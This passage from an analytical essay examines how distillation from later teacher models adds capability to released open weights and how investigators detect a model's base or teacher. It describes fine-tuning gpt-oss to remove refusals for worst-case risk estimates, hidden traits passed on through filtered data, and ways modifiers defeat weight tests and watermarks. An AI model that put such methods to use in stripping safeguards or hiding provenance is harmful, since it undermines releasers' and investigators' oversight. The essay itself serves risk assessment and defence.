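The weights and the training method may interact. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% after reinforcement learning, far above the 7.9% scored by its ordinary instruction-trained version.

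### Changing the teacher on a fixed base

Guha and colleagues also compared three teachers using the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each teacher supplied 31,600 examples. On mathematics questions, the student averaged 44.2 across the eight tests after learning from QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, 41.6 from R1, and 30.6 from Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. The teachers ranked in the same order on programming questions.

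QwQ-32B was the better teacher, although R1 itself is stronger on several of the tests, by 23 points on one. A releaser's forecast of how capable future teachers will be may therefore be a poor guide to how much those teachers can add to a given set of weights. Which teacher was better also depended on the skill tested. After training on mathematics questions, R1's student scored 14.9 on programming and QwQ's scored 10.9.

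Some choices of teacher make little difference. *AgentMath* (2025) compares a DeepSeek teacher with a Qwen teacher for the base Qwen3-8B, using 20,000 training problems. The two students scored within two percentage points of each other on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

### Changing both

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, tested every pairing of eleven teachers and five base models. Each teacher answered the same 5,000 mathematics problems three times. The researchers trained each base model separately on each set of answers and averaged the three results for each pairing. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) uses a smaller grid of three teachers and four students to compare ways of selecting training examples. Part of the grid from Yang, Lai and colleagues follows, with average scores on four mathematics tests.

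| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen-3-14B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 29.6 | 28.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 | 28.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 61.2 | 33.0 | 27.1 |
| Nemotron-Super | 82.3 | 72.2 | 56.4 | 33.0 | 23.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 54.1 | 40.2 | 18.2 | 14.5 |

The 14-billion-parameter student scored 4.9 points higher when trained on R1's answers than on Nemotron-Super's, but the 3-billion-parameter student scored 3.4 points lower. Yang and colleagues conclude that how well a teacher's answers work depends heavily on the student.

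The whole grid supports a milder conclusion. Applying the formula for $I_{bt}$ to all 55 scores and summing squared differences from the average attributes about 91% of the variation to the choice of base, 9% to the choice of teacher and under 1% to the particular combination. The last figure includes chance differences between training runs. Among teachers of the same student, about nine tenths of the variation is common to all five students, and leaving out Phi, the worst teacher for each of them, barely changes this. A teacher that suits one student usually suits the others, but identifying such a teacher in advance is much harder. The teacher's own test score had an average correlation of only 0.23 with the students' results, and the teacher's size had almost none.

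The grid has no control without a teacher, so some of the 91% comes from differences the bases would have had anyway, and these percentages are not shares of a gain. The figure also depends on the models in the grid. The bases ranged from 3 to 14 billion parameters and came from different generations, while every teacher was a reasoning model that could already solve most of the problems. With five similar bases and a wider range of teachers, the teacher's share would have been much larger.

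Yang and colleagues also found a cheap way to predict which answers will suit a student. For each token in a teacher's answer, they take its rank among the student's own predictions and its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave it. They then divide one total by the other:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}_k,\, r_{\max})}{\sum_k \text{surprisal}_k}$$

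The cap $r_{\max}$, set at 100, stops a few very unusual tokens from dominating the ratio. The ratio is low for answers that the student was unlikely to write but whose tokens were still among its top candidates. The ratio's correlation with the students' results averaged 0.86 in absolute value, and 200 answers from each teacher were enough to estimate the ratio.

When the researchers used the ratio to pick the best of 33 answers to each problem, drawn from all eleven teachers, four of the five students did better than they had with any single teacher. This result matters more to a releaser than the averages do, because a determined modifier will not choose a teacher at random. A test with one convenient teacher, or an average over several, will therefore underestimate the capability the weights can reach. Mixing teachers also makes the gain harder to attribute, since it may come from eleven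 teachers at once.

### When the teacher and student share an ancestor

Subliminal learning is an extreme case of interaction between weights and data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. A teacher trained to favour a particular animal produced data from which the researchers removed every explicit reference to the animal. A student trained on that data came to prefer the same animal. The effect did not appear between models that had started from different random weights. Cloud and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that if two models start from the same weights, training one on the other's outputs moves it towards the other, whatever the outputs are about. On this account, neither the data nor the student's weights would produce the preference alone.

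Tang and colleagues tested how much a teacher and a student must have in common for the student to pick up the teacher's preference for an animal. They used small open models whose makers had published versions differing in one respect at a time. Teachers with the preference produced sequences of numbers, and students trained on them. Each student had a matched control that trained, with the same settings, on numbers from a model without the preference. They counted the runs in which a student favoured the animal more than any control did, and measured the size of the effect in those runs.

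| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Runs above every control | Median effect in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Sharing a base therefore makes transfer much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. Even the last row understates the difference, because it leaves out the 81% of runs that did not beat every control. Some versions passed on a preference well but acquired one poorly, and others did the reverse, so a result for one model teaching another may not hold if teacher and student swap roles.

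*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a setting where sharing the teacher's base gave students no advantage. In all eight conditions tested, students from a separately trained base acquired the trait at least as well. The paper's explanation is that this kind of transfer relies on relationships between tokens that different models learn in similar ways. Whether a shared base matters seems to depend on how the trait is transmitted.

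Most of this work concerns odd but harmless preferences, such as one for bears. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) extends this work to a capability. A student with the same ancestor as its teacher recovered a substantial part of the teacher's gain on a programming test. In two other pairs, where the ancestors were incompatible, the students gained nothing measurable, although their teachers' advantages were much larger. In one of those pairs, the estimated gain was +0.61 points, with an interval from −4.27 to 5.49, so a small gain remains possible.

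Ordinary distillation is different, because the teacher's outputs demonstrate the skill explicitly. R1's worked solutions improved Llama models, which share no ancestor with R1. A modifier who has training examples that explicitly teach a dangerous subject can probably use them on many bases, so the interaction will tend to be small. It could be large if the dangerous content has been filtered out of the examples and the teacher descends from the released weights. A developer that publishes a base and sells access to a stronger model built on it has some reason to test for a large interaction, though the evidence so far comes from a few small models.

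### The answer depends on the scale

Even a complete grid does not settle how large an interaction is, because the result depends on how the scores are expressed. In the invented table of bases A and B, the interaction is +5 percentage points, so the teacher appears to help B more. Researchers often convert percentages to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the proportion of correct answers. On that scale, going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The two gains become

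$$\text{A: } \ln\frac{0.50}{0.50} - \ln\frac{0.10}{0.90} \approx 2.20 \qquad \text{B: } \ln\frac{0.65}{0.35} - \ln\frac{0.20}{0.80} \approx 2.01$$

and the interaction is about −0.19. The teacher multiplies A's odds of success by 9 and B's by about 7.4, so now it appears to help A more. Counting failures reverses the answer again, since the teacher removes 44% of A's failures and 56% of B's.

All three calculations are correct. The choice between them matters most when scores are near the top or bottom of a test's range. On MATH-500, R1's student scored only 2.7 points higher than its counterpart, but because both models scored above 90%, that gap amounted to about a third fewer mistakes.

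R1 gives a higher average score than Nemotron-Super with the 14-billion-parameter student but a lower one with the 3-billion-parameter student. This reversal survives any rescaling of the average scores that preserves their order. Bases A and B provide only a difference in the size of two gains, which is less robust because such a rescaling can eliminate it or change its sign.

A releaser can avoid some of this difficulty when checking whether the modified weights pass the hazard threshold, because the check depends on a single score, and a score of 65 is above a threshold of 60 on any scale that keeps scores in order. The scale matters when dividing a joint gain between the parties. Each party would prefer the scale that gives it the smallest share, so they should agree on one before they see the results.

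### Carrying the results over to hazardous domains

None of these grids includes a hazard test. Yang and colleagues worked mainly on mathematics, with some checks on GPQA, and say they have not applied their method to programming or other very different fields. There is a stronger case for extending the results to cyberattacks than to biology or chemistry. Cyberattack skills overlap with ordinary programming, and a computer can often check whether an attempt worked, while biology and chemistry need more specialised knowledge.

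In DeepSeek's experiments, training on R1's outputs beat reinforcement learning on the same weights by 25.6 points on AIME but only 7.1 on GPQA Diamond. The smaller gain on GPQA Diamond may reflect R1's training set, which had about 395,000 mathematics examples and only about 10,000 in science and engineering. A teacher focused on science might have added much more, so the results don't establish that teachers add less wherever a test requires knowledge.

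The contribution of the weights, measured on one capability, may not carry over to another at all. In a grid scored on mathematics, one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could score the same as an unfiltered one, even though the two differ in hazardous knowledge, which matters most to a releaser.

A teacher's contribution depends on its skill and on which of its outputs a modifier can obtain, so a hazard grid has to use only outputs that the modifier could get despite the teacher's safeguards. Kaunismaa and colleagues' result, which used outputs the safeguards permitted, is more relevant here than a mathematics score from a teacher that answers every request.

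Modifiers in biology also can't check most of a teacher's answers. Guha and colleagues found that filtering out doubtful answers gave no significant improvement in mathematics, programming or science. If the same is true of hazardous subjects, a modifier loses little by training on everything the teacher writes. However, the teachers in that study were right often enough for this to work, and a teacher that often makes mistakes about laboratory work might make the student model considerably worse.

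A developer could learn more by running a smaller grid before release, with its own weights, one or two likely substitutes, and harmless questions from the hazardous field. The grid could include teachers from several past years to see whether newer ones add more. Any projection from that trend would be uncertain, because a teacher's score is only weakly linked to its students' results. Yang and colleagues' teachers all scored between 71 and 93, too narrow a range to show what effect a far stronger teacher would have.

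## Finding out which weights and which teacher a model came from

A crossed experiment needs a known base, a known teacher and known training data. An investigator who finds a dangerous model online may have only its finished weights. The modifier may have reason to disclose nothing, having broken a licence or a teacher provider's terms of service. Many harmless modifiers don't document their work either. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count by Horwitz and colleagues in which more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, had no documented parentage. The site lets people name their base model, but doesn't require it or check the answer.

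Tests on a model's weights can often identify the base model it came from. The teacher is harder to identify because it affects the student only through the text the student learned from. The teacher's provider can make detection easier by marking the teacher's outputs before anyone trains on them.

### Testing whether two sets of weights share an ancestor

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy's weights still closely resemble those of its base. Two models trained from different random starting weights lack this resemblance, even if their developers used the same training data.

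*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact statistical test of whether two models are unrelated, using only their weights. Each layer of a model contains many hidden units, each of which computes a number. Reordering the units, along with their connections, leaves the model's output unchanged. Random starting weights put the units in no particular order, so the units of two unrelated models should match no better in their existing order than in a shuffled one. The test measures how similar the two models are, shuffles one model's units many times, and counts how often a shuffled version is at least as similar. That count gives a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models were unrelated. With 99 shuffles, the p-value can be no lower than 0.01.

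A faster version pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks how closely the pairing follows the original order. Real layers have thousands of units, and even with ten, the chance of reproducing that order exactly by luck is one in 3,628,800.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the architecture of Meta's Llama 2. The test gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. One of the descendants had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on, so the origin of a model's weights can be detectable even after very heavy modification.

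The exact test requires both models to have the same architecture. Someone who modifies a model can also defeat the test by reordering the hidden units after fine-tuning. This can hide a real relationship, but it can't make an unrelated model look like a descendant. Zhu and colleagues' second test first matches up the units of the two models, so it works even when the units have been reordered or the architectures differ. It gives no exact p-value, although its output behaved like one on 141 unrelated pairs and was almost zero for every related pair they tried. It also identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had reused in a smaller model.

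Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid the reordering problem differently. In each block of a model, they multiply the matrix that takes signals in by the matrix that sends them out. Reordering the hidden units between the two matrices leaves the product $M$ unchanged. Training gives the products a similar component even in unrelated models, so they subtract it:

$$R = M - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}\,I$$

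Here $d$ is the width of the model, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $M$. The method compares the remainders $R$ of the two models block by block and averages the similarities. Related models score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0.

This score perfectly separated related from unrelated pairs among 52 pairs of very small networks and among 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million parameters. It also correctly sorted ten public models into three descendants of Llama 2 and seven unrelated models of the same design. To judge whether a score is high enough, Thakur and Khoury compare it with the highest score among models known to be unrelated. If only seven such models exist, the lowest false-match rate this can guarantee is one in eight. The two models must also have the same number of layers and the same width. Because the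 score is the same in both directions, it can't show which model is the parent, though release dates often will.

Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes. They tested 15 models, whose makers had documented their parentage, against eight candidate base models. The tool found all 13 true parents and produced no false matches in the other 107 comparisons. The actual false-match rate could still be almost 3%. At that rate, scanning all 2.9 million models on Hugging Face would produce many false accusations, so the tool gives no firm verdict when the evidence is only suggestive.

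Modifiers sometimes merge several models by averaging their weights. The same tool can estimate each parent's proportion, and for one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true values. These are proportions of the weights, so a parent that supplies a fifth of the average could still supply most of a dangerous skill.

Weight comparisons are easier to interpret alongside results for unrelated models. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between measurements of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued over the number for days until someone compared it with the range for unrelated pairs, roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

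None of these weight tests can identify a model's teacher. Zhu et al. and Thakur and Khoury both define a student trained from random weights as unrelated to its teacher, however closely it imitates the teacher's answers. A weight test can therefore link a dangerous model to whoever released its original weights without identifying who provided the teacher.

### Detecting the teacher behind an open-weight student

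In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) try to identify a student model's teacher by comparing its outputs with those of candidate teachers. They need the student's weights and query access to each candidate, but no training data. For image classifiers, they generate artificial images that the student classifies with confidence. They then run each candidate on the same images and choose the one whose probabilities are closest to the student's.

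With 100 artificial images, the method picked the right teacher from four candidates 87% of the time on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and from three candidates 75% of the time on the larger ImageNet. A version for text-to-image models picked the right teacher every time. In all these tests, the true teacher was always one of the candidates. When Shi and colleagues instead tested whether a particular teacher had taught a particular student, accuracy across 30 pairs of image generators was 86% at best.

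The method also fails when the teacher had only a modest influence. Shi and colleagues trained student classifiers on a weighted mixture of correct labels and the teacher's outputs. When the teacher's outputs had less than half the weight, a student could be as far from its own teacher as from an unrelated model. They tested only image models and left language models for later work.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, take up language models. Their method needs a reference, ideally an earlier version of the student from before the suspected distillation. Each candidate teacher answers the same public questions. For each answer $y$ to a question $x$, they calculate

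$$f = \ell_R(x,y) - \ell_S(x,y)$$

where $\ell$ is the average surprisal per token under the reference $R$ or the student $S$. A high score means that the student predicts this teacher's text much better than the reference did.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that teacher A's answers have a surprisal of 1.2 under the reference and 0.9 under the student, while teacher B's have 0.8 and 0.7. B's answers have the lower surprisal under the student, so a comparison without a reference would choose B. But from the reference to the student, surprisal falls by 0.3 for A's answers and only 0.1 for B's, which points to A. In their experiments, methods without a reference often chose the wrong teacher because some teachers write text that is easy for any model to predict.

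Rawat and colleagues trained 19 student models with known teachers, and their method picked the right teacher from four candidates every time. They also tested seven public models known to have trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the method picked R1 from ten candidates for all seven.

It is harder to decide whether any candidate was the teacher, because that requires a threshold for how far ahead the leading candidate must be. The method detected the teacher for all 12 students of two reasoning models, but for only one of seven students of a Llama model that writes no reasoning traces. The researchers then removed the true teacher from the list and counted how often the method wrongly identified another model. It did so for none of the 19 students when the threshold was set partly using other students of the same teacher, and for five when it was set without them. An investigator faced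 with a new teacher would have to set the threshold without them too.

The method relies heavily on reasoning traces. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, it failed to identify R1 for any of its students. Providers of closed models often hide these traces, so the method is least reliable for many of the teachers that people most want to check. Accuracy also fell to half when distillation used heavily customised instructions, and an unsuitable reference could reduce it to zero. The researchers did not test students with several successive teachers, or say which model the method would identify if one teacher wrote the training text and another paraphrased it. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* traces individual sentences instead, and reports that this can identify the true teacher "to some extent".

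### Watermarks and fingerprints that survive into a student

A teacher provider can bias its model's word choices in a pattern that only the provider can recognise. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" at each position. The teacher produces green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A student trained on enough of this text picks up a weaker version of the same bias.

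To test a suspect, the provider measures its average probability of choosing a green token, $g$, over $n$ different contexts. For a model that never trained on the marked text, the expected value is 0.5. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a cautious p-value:

$$p = e^{-2n(g-0.5)^2}$$

If $g$ is 0.55 over 1,000 contexts, $p$ is about 0.007, which is fairly strong evidence. If $g$ is 0.52, $p$ is about 0.45 and the provider has learned almost nothing. With 10,000 contexts and $g$ still at 0.52, $p$ falls to about 0.0003, so a faint mark is detectable with enough contexts.

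Xu and colleagues improve on the simple scheme by favouring green tokens to which a stand-in student already assigns high probability, because a real student will learn those more readily. They tested their method on 100 students trained on marked text and 100 on unmarked text. In the most realistic setting, where the provider could see only the student's outputs and the student differed from the stand-in, it detected 55% of the marked students, compared with 24% for the simple scheme. Neither method flagged an unmarked student. Because the improved method still missed 45% of the marked students, a negative result is weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the teacher's text.

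A stronger mark is easier to detect but makes the teacher worse. In the reported examples from school mathematics, the teacher's accuracy was around 80% at a low strength and 40% at a high one. The mark also fades as unmarked text makes up more of the student's training data. A provider that marks only suspicious requests, to spare its ordinary customers, will find detection harder.

*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports better detection for a watermark designed for models made up of many specialised parts. For two watermarked teachers, the test flagged 79.2% and 81.1% of texts from students trained on their output. It also flagged 1.4% and 1.3% of texts from students of unmarked teachers, slightly above the intended 1%, and the paper recommends including such students when setting the threshold. A 55% detection rate falls far short of the stricter goal in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized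 Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), which is that a watermark should almost always pass to the student, almost never cause a false alarm, and barely affect the accuracy of either model.

All these schemes work only if the provider marked the text before the modifier obtained it. They can't help with older, unmarked outputs, and a modifier running a published teacher can leave out any marking applied only during text generation.

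### Detection does not measure a teacher's contribution

A test can show that a teacher was used without showing how much capability it added. Rawat and colleagues checked one small student every few steps during its training and could identify each of three teachers after only 32 examples, which would rarely be enough training to add much skill.

The results from their finished students support the same point. The table shows the MATH-500 scores of four versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The three trained versions learned from the same set of questions.

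| Teacher | MATH-500 score | Gain over the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 34.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.6 | 8.0 |

The method identified the right teacher for all three students, though one had gained nearly six times as much as another. According to *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026), accuracy and watermark detector results measure different properties. One can rise while the other falls, since a stronger watermark may make the teacher's answers less accurate and therefore less useful to learn from.

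In the invented example, perfect tests could show that the model scoring 65 descends from the released weights and learned from the later teacher, but not that the teacher added 17 points. Showing that would require training a control model the same way but without the teacher, which is possible only if we know everything else the modifier used.

### The 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models

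During 2026, American AI companies and government agencies accused Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of American ones. Several of the accused companies publish their weights. The alleged distillation mostly came before release, so the company accused of it is also the one that released the weights. Proving it poses the same problem as proving that someone distilled from a teacher after the weights were released.

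In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of creating more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that Anthropic based this on unusual patterns of use and on account records that it said led to specific researchers. If those records are accurate, they establish that people collected a great deal of Claude's output and suggest who did so. Models trained on R1's outputs improved substantially with far fewer examples, so training on 16 million exchanges could certainly have improved a model. But the records can't show how many of the exchanges anyone used for training, which models they trained, or what effect the training had.

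In September, three American agencies (CISA, the NSA and the FBI) made broader claims in a joint advisory. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the advisory named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies claimed that these companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also claimed that the outputs were used to train particular models, including DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and Moonshot's Kimi series. These claims carry weight because the agencies may have access to secret intelligence, but Help Net Security describes no test of any model's weights and no estimate of how much a model gained.

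If the agencies are right about R1, some of what the Qwen and Llama models learned from it in DeepSeek's experiments would have originally come from American teacher models.

OpenAI made a narrower claim about events in July. It said it had disrupted a campaign to obtain its models' hidden reasoning, involving a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and attributed a core part of it to individuals associated with Moonshot. According to a report from the news agency ANI in The Tribune, OpenAI was unsure whether a single actor was behind all the activity. OpenAI's evidence concerns attempts to obtain training material and doesn't establish that Moonshot directed them or trained a model on the results.

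Moonshot has issued a denial about its model Kimi K3. OpenAI's account doesn't refute the denial, because people associated with a company can collect material that the company never uses in a particular model, but a denial alone gives outsiders nothing to check. Moonshot's training records would be much better evidence. Outsiders could also apply the method of Rawat and colleagues, with an earlier Kimi model as the reference, but that method works worst when teachers hide their reasoning, as the suspected teachers do.

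Rawat and colleagues applied their method to some of the disputed models. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top of the candidate teachers for DeepSeek-R1. R1 also tended to use unusual characters, which is typical of o1. R1 was the leading candidate for Alibaba's later QwQ-32B. The researchers call these results preliminary because the candidates may have learned from one another and real models may have had several teachers. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the study. Others can use the published method to repeat the analysis, which isn't possible with private account records.

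Some developers have disclosed their teachers. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train Qwen2.5-72B. Such disclosure is better evidence than any detection method provides, because it identifies the weights, the teacher and the data. But it is available only when developers choose to publish, and one university's work with a Qwen model doesn't show how Alibaba trained its own models.

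Even full disclosure may leave the teacher's effect unclear. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the American research institute Ai2, argues that much distillation passes through several stages, which obscure the original teacher's effect. He describes a developer who uses a GPT model to produce examples for a small program that turns PDF files into clean text, runs the program on a huge collection of documents, and trains a new model from scratch on the result. Lambert asks whether that model counts as distilled from GPT. A weight test would find no ancestor, and teacher detection would probably find little, because human authors wrote most of the text.

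Lambert's own institute distils from both open and closed models, so he has an interest in how people judge the practice. But OpenAI, on the opposite side of the dispute, described something similar in a letter to Congress in February. It said Chinese developers had moved on to multi-stage pipelines combining generated data, large-scale cleaning and further training on preferences. Lambert's argument shows that a teacher's effect can be hard to measure, but the effect may still be large. The GPT model in his example might have been essential or easily replaced.

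The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The account records, the advisory and the detection results are compatible with either view. The developers are best placed to settle the question, because they could train comparable models with and without the American outputs.

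## What the release would have led to without later teachers

Training comparable models with and without a teacher's outputs shows what the teacher added. A releaser can defend itself with the same comparison, arguing that its weights would have stayed below the hazard threshold if nobody had built the later teacher. This is true in the invented example, where the threshold is 60 and the weights reach 65 with the later teacher and 48 without it.

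The strength of the defence depends on what else is removed along with the later teachers. The comparison could assume that all progress stopped on release day, that data and methods improved but teachers did not, or that only the teachers the releaser could not have foreseen were missing.

### Three ways to take the later teacher away

The table applies each version to the invented example. The gain to be explained is 35 points, from 30 as shipped to 65.

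| Comparison world | Score the weights reach | Part of the gain charged to the release |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers, data and methods frozen on release day | 40 | 10 |
| Later public data and methods, but no stronger teacher | 48 | 18 |
| Later data and methods, plus teachers the releaser could have foreseen | 48 to 65 | 18 to 35 |

Freezing everything on release day is practical, because it is the only version a releaser can test before publishing. But it also makes the releaser's share depend heavily on the exact date. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as released on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5, a stronger closed model from the same company, on 7 August. If everything is frozen on 5 August, GPT-5 is a later teacher, and nothing a modifier learns from it counts against the release. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss-120b three days later, all of it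 would count. This rule rewards a developer for publishing weights just before its own stronger model comes out, although the danger to the public is the same either way.

Allowing later data and methods avoids this problem but makes the comparison harder to define. Later models wrote much of the public data that appeared after the release. Keeping that data brings back some of the stronger teacher's influence, while removing it leaves out much of what modifiers use. One workable rule is to keep any data that the best teacher available on release day could have written, though applying it to a real dataset would take a good deal of guesswork.

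Growth without a stronger teacher may also be much larger than the 8 points in the example. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 two months later. According to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, both use the same base model and every improvement came from post-training. The score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting software flaws, and from 77.2 to 84.5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find them. Z.AI credits expanded reinforcement learning and synthetic training environments, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

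The developer reported these benchmark scores itself, but there is independent evidence that the ability is practical. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

The model card does not say whether a stronger model helped build the training tasks, so GLM-5.3 may or may not have improved without a stronger teacher. If it did, two months of better training more than doubled its score on a hazardous capability, and a releaser would be mistaken to attribute such growth to later teachers.

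The version with foreseeable teachers gives no single score, because the score depends on what the releaser knew or should have known. In the example, a foreseeable teacher would have to add 12 points to raise the weights from 48 to the threshold of 60. If the releaser should have expected a gain of at least 12 points, its defence fails, even if the actual teacher was stronger than anyone had predicted. If it could have expected a gain of only 7 points, the comparison score is 55, and the last 10 points are not attributed to the releaser.

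### OpenAI's release-day test of gpt-oss

The fullest published attempt to measure a release-day score is OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an adversary with technical expertise, strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect data on dangerous subjects, and a seven-figure dollar budget for compute. This adversary could not have built such a model from scratch but could train it much further. OpenAI simulated this adversary using its own most effective training methods.

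The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then gave the model a web browser and continued reinforcement learning on public datasets, private datasets, and exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI added these exercises because, in early experiments, the model fell furthest short of human experts at debugging protocols. To make them, the researchers had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into protocols from the internet.

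The next table compares the fine-tuned model with o3 and with the leading open models of the time.

| Biology test | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge of laboratory work | 1 point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Lower | Within noise of all three models tested |
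| Troubleshooting experts' unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly higher, even before fine-tuning |
| Four external tests, on average | Similar | About 3–5 points above DeepSeek-R1-0528 |

The fine-tuned model still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which a model reaches in biology when it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The fine-tuned model mostly scored below o3, so it was probably below that level too.

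The comparison with other open models is weaker because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model and tested the others as released. OpenAI acknowledges in the study that this underestimated what the others could do. The underestimate mainly affects the assessment of marginal risk and does not change the score that the released weights can reach.

Training in cyberattack skills achieved much less. The researchers used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately flawed program or system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On professional-level challenges kept out of training, the score rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss beat o3. Without hints, no model completed any task in five simulated computer networks.

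The study's explanation for the difference is that most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and from browsing, whereas on the cyber tests the original model never refused and browsing gave it useful information only 4% of the time.

Even this release-day test included a teacher. OpenAI reports no biology run without o3's exercises, so their contribution is unknown. In the cyber work, it tried a more direct form of distillation by fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, both in their original form and after gpt-oss had reworded them. Neither version improved the score.

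That result is some evidence that a stronger teacher doesn't always add hazardous capability. But it covers only one teacher, which had a modest lead, and a small set of challenges. The model's most common failures were also general, such as wasting time on slow commands and abandoning promising approaches too soon. A later teacher without these failures might add more capability.

OpenAI also had a stronger biological model than o3 at the time, ChatGPT Agent, which it had released in July 2025 and was treating as "High" in biology. The study lists no training data from it. An outside modifier would have had to get around ChatGPT Agent's safeguards, which is a fair reason to leave it out of a realistic test but not a worst-case one. By its own account, the study may also have fallen short of the maximum because its training sets were small, its tools were basic, and it did not try further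 pre-training on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. So the measured score may be too low even for release day.

The test could not include teachers that did not yet exist. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the student, gpt-oss-120b, scores about 141 and the teacher, o3, scores 147. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scores 159. The teacher in the test was about 6 points ahead of the student, and less than nine months after the student's release there was one about 19 points ahead. The index does not measure hazard, and a teacher's own score is a poor guide to how well it teaches. Still, an experiment with o3 gives little idea of what a teacher with three times the lead could do.

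Few other developers have published anything comparable. Casper and colleagues, who mainly surveyed models released up to 2025, knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. The closest later work is Thinking Machines' study of its Inkling models.

Z.AI announced a two-week delay for safety testing of GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model card gives cyber scores for the finished model but none for a version trained specifically to attack. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI helped write, include distillation among the modifications a worst-case analysis must cover. Casper and colleagues note that researchers had not yet studied distillation as an attack on models designed to resist tampering.

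### The later teacher as an independent intervention

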